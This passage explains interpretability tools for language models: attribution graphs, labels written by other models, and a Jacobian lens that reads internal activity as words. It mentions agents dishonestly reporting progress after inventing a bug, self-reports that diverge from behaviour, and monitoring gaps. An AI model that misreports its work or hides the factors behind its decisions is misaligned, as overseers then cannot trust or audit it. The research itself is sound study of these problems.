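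### Whether Rudin's dilemma applies

Rudin argued that an explanation is either good enough to replace the black box or wrong somewhere. The replacement model disagrees with the original on half the test prompts, so it is clearly wrong somewhere. The corrected version always agrees, but only because the researchers copied the missing part of each output from the original, and large enough corrections would make even a very poor imitation agree.

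However, researchers can test a graph by changing features inside the original network and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the rough size stayed the same, which supports the claim that the model computes them separately. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits, because suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic would predict. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of an actual change. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably in later layers.

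Rudin's dilemma therefore still applies, but it is less serious here than for LIME, because error nodes mark some of the gaps and researchers can test a particular path. However, a graph can also be wrong in ways that error nodes don't show. For example, on a prompt asking what Copenhagen is the capital of, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into the first layer. If the original network really works through such a chain, the simpler graph is wrong about it.

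### Labels written by another model

An attribution graph is of little use until someone works out what its features represent. Hundreds of nodes may remain even after researchers remove the less important ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves the final interpretation to human experts. To save labour, researchers can show another language model the passages that most strongly activate a feature and ask it for a short label.

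In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced a way to score such labels. A language model receives a label and some text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The score depends on how closely its predictions correlate with the real activity. Suppose a feature responds strongly to French cities and weakly to Berlin:

| | Paris | Lyon | Berlin | dog | run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
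| Real activity | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "French cities" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Predicted from "European cities" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The test would reject a label such as "animals", but it can't choose between these two.

When one opaque model explains another, people can compare a label with the feature's real activity without knowing how the labelling model works, so that model does not necessarily need its own explanation. This setup makes failures harder to diagnose, though, because a low score could mean that the label is bad or that the model making the predictions misapplied it.

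The score also tests only when a feature is active, not what the network does with it. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. One feature in their graph responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, but they grouped it with the Michael Jordan features because of its role on that prompt. A label based on the passages that activate the feature most might not have mentioned him. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. No automatic method of grouping features was good enough for all their purposes, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed one to reduce the manual work.

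### Reading the words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues do without labels by translating a model's internal activity into its own vocabulary. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words the activity at a given layer makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Like a saliency map, it uses derivatives, but it averages them over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer),

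where h is the list of numbers that represents a token at a layer. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. Applying J to the activity at a layer, and then the model's usual step for turning numbers into words, gives a ranked list of words.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements on 50 questions that also depended on an unstated fact changed the answer as intended 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. The lens can therefore reveal steps a model uses without writing them down.

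In another experiment that bears directly on self-explanation, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the same way. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This shows that a model's reports and behaviour can depend on different internal representations, so a model could describe its own processing wrongly even without any training to mislead. The experiment doesn't show how often reports and behaviour differ in normal use, because the researchers caused this split themselves.

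Peters objected that giving a reason influences what a person does later but leaves a machine unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found a way to make reasons influence a model. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about principles such as honesty when somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train it to do the tasks differently. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which a software agent had invented a bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the internal representations of ethical words that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. But this influence took deliberate training, which an ordinary explanation doesn't involve.

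The lens captures at most 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activity. It can name only concepts that have a single token, and it doesn't show how the words it lists are related. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. Anthropic also developed the models used in the main experiments, though outsiders can examine results for some open-source models.

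A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the length of a line. If an auditor applied the lens to a bank's language model and never saw the word "postcode", the bank could still have refused people because of where they live.
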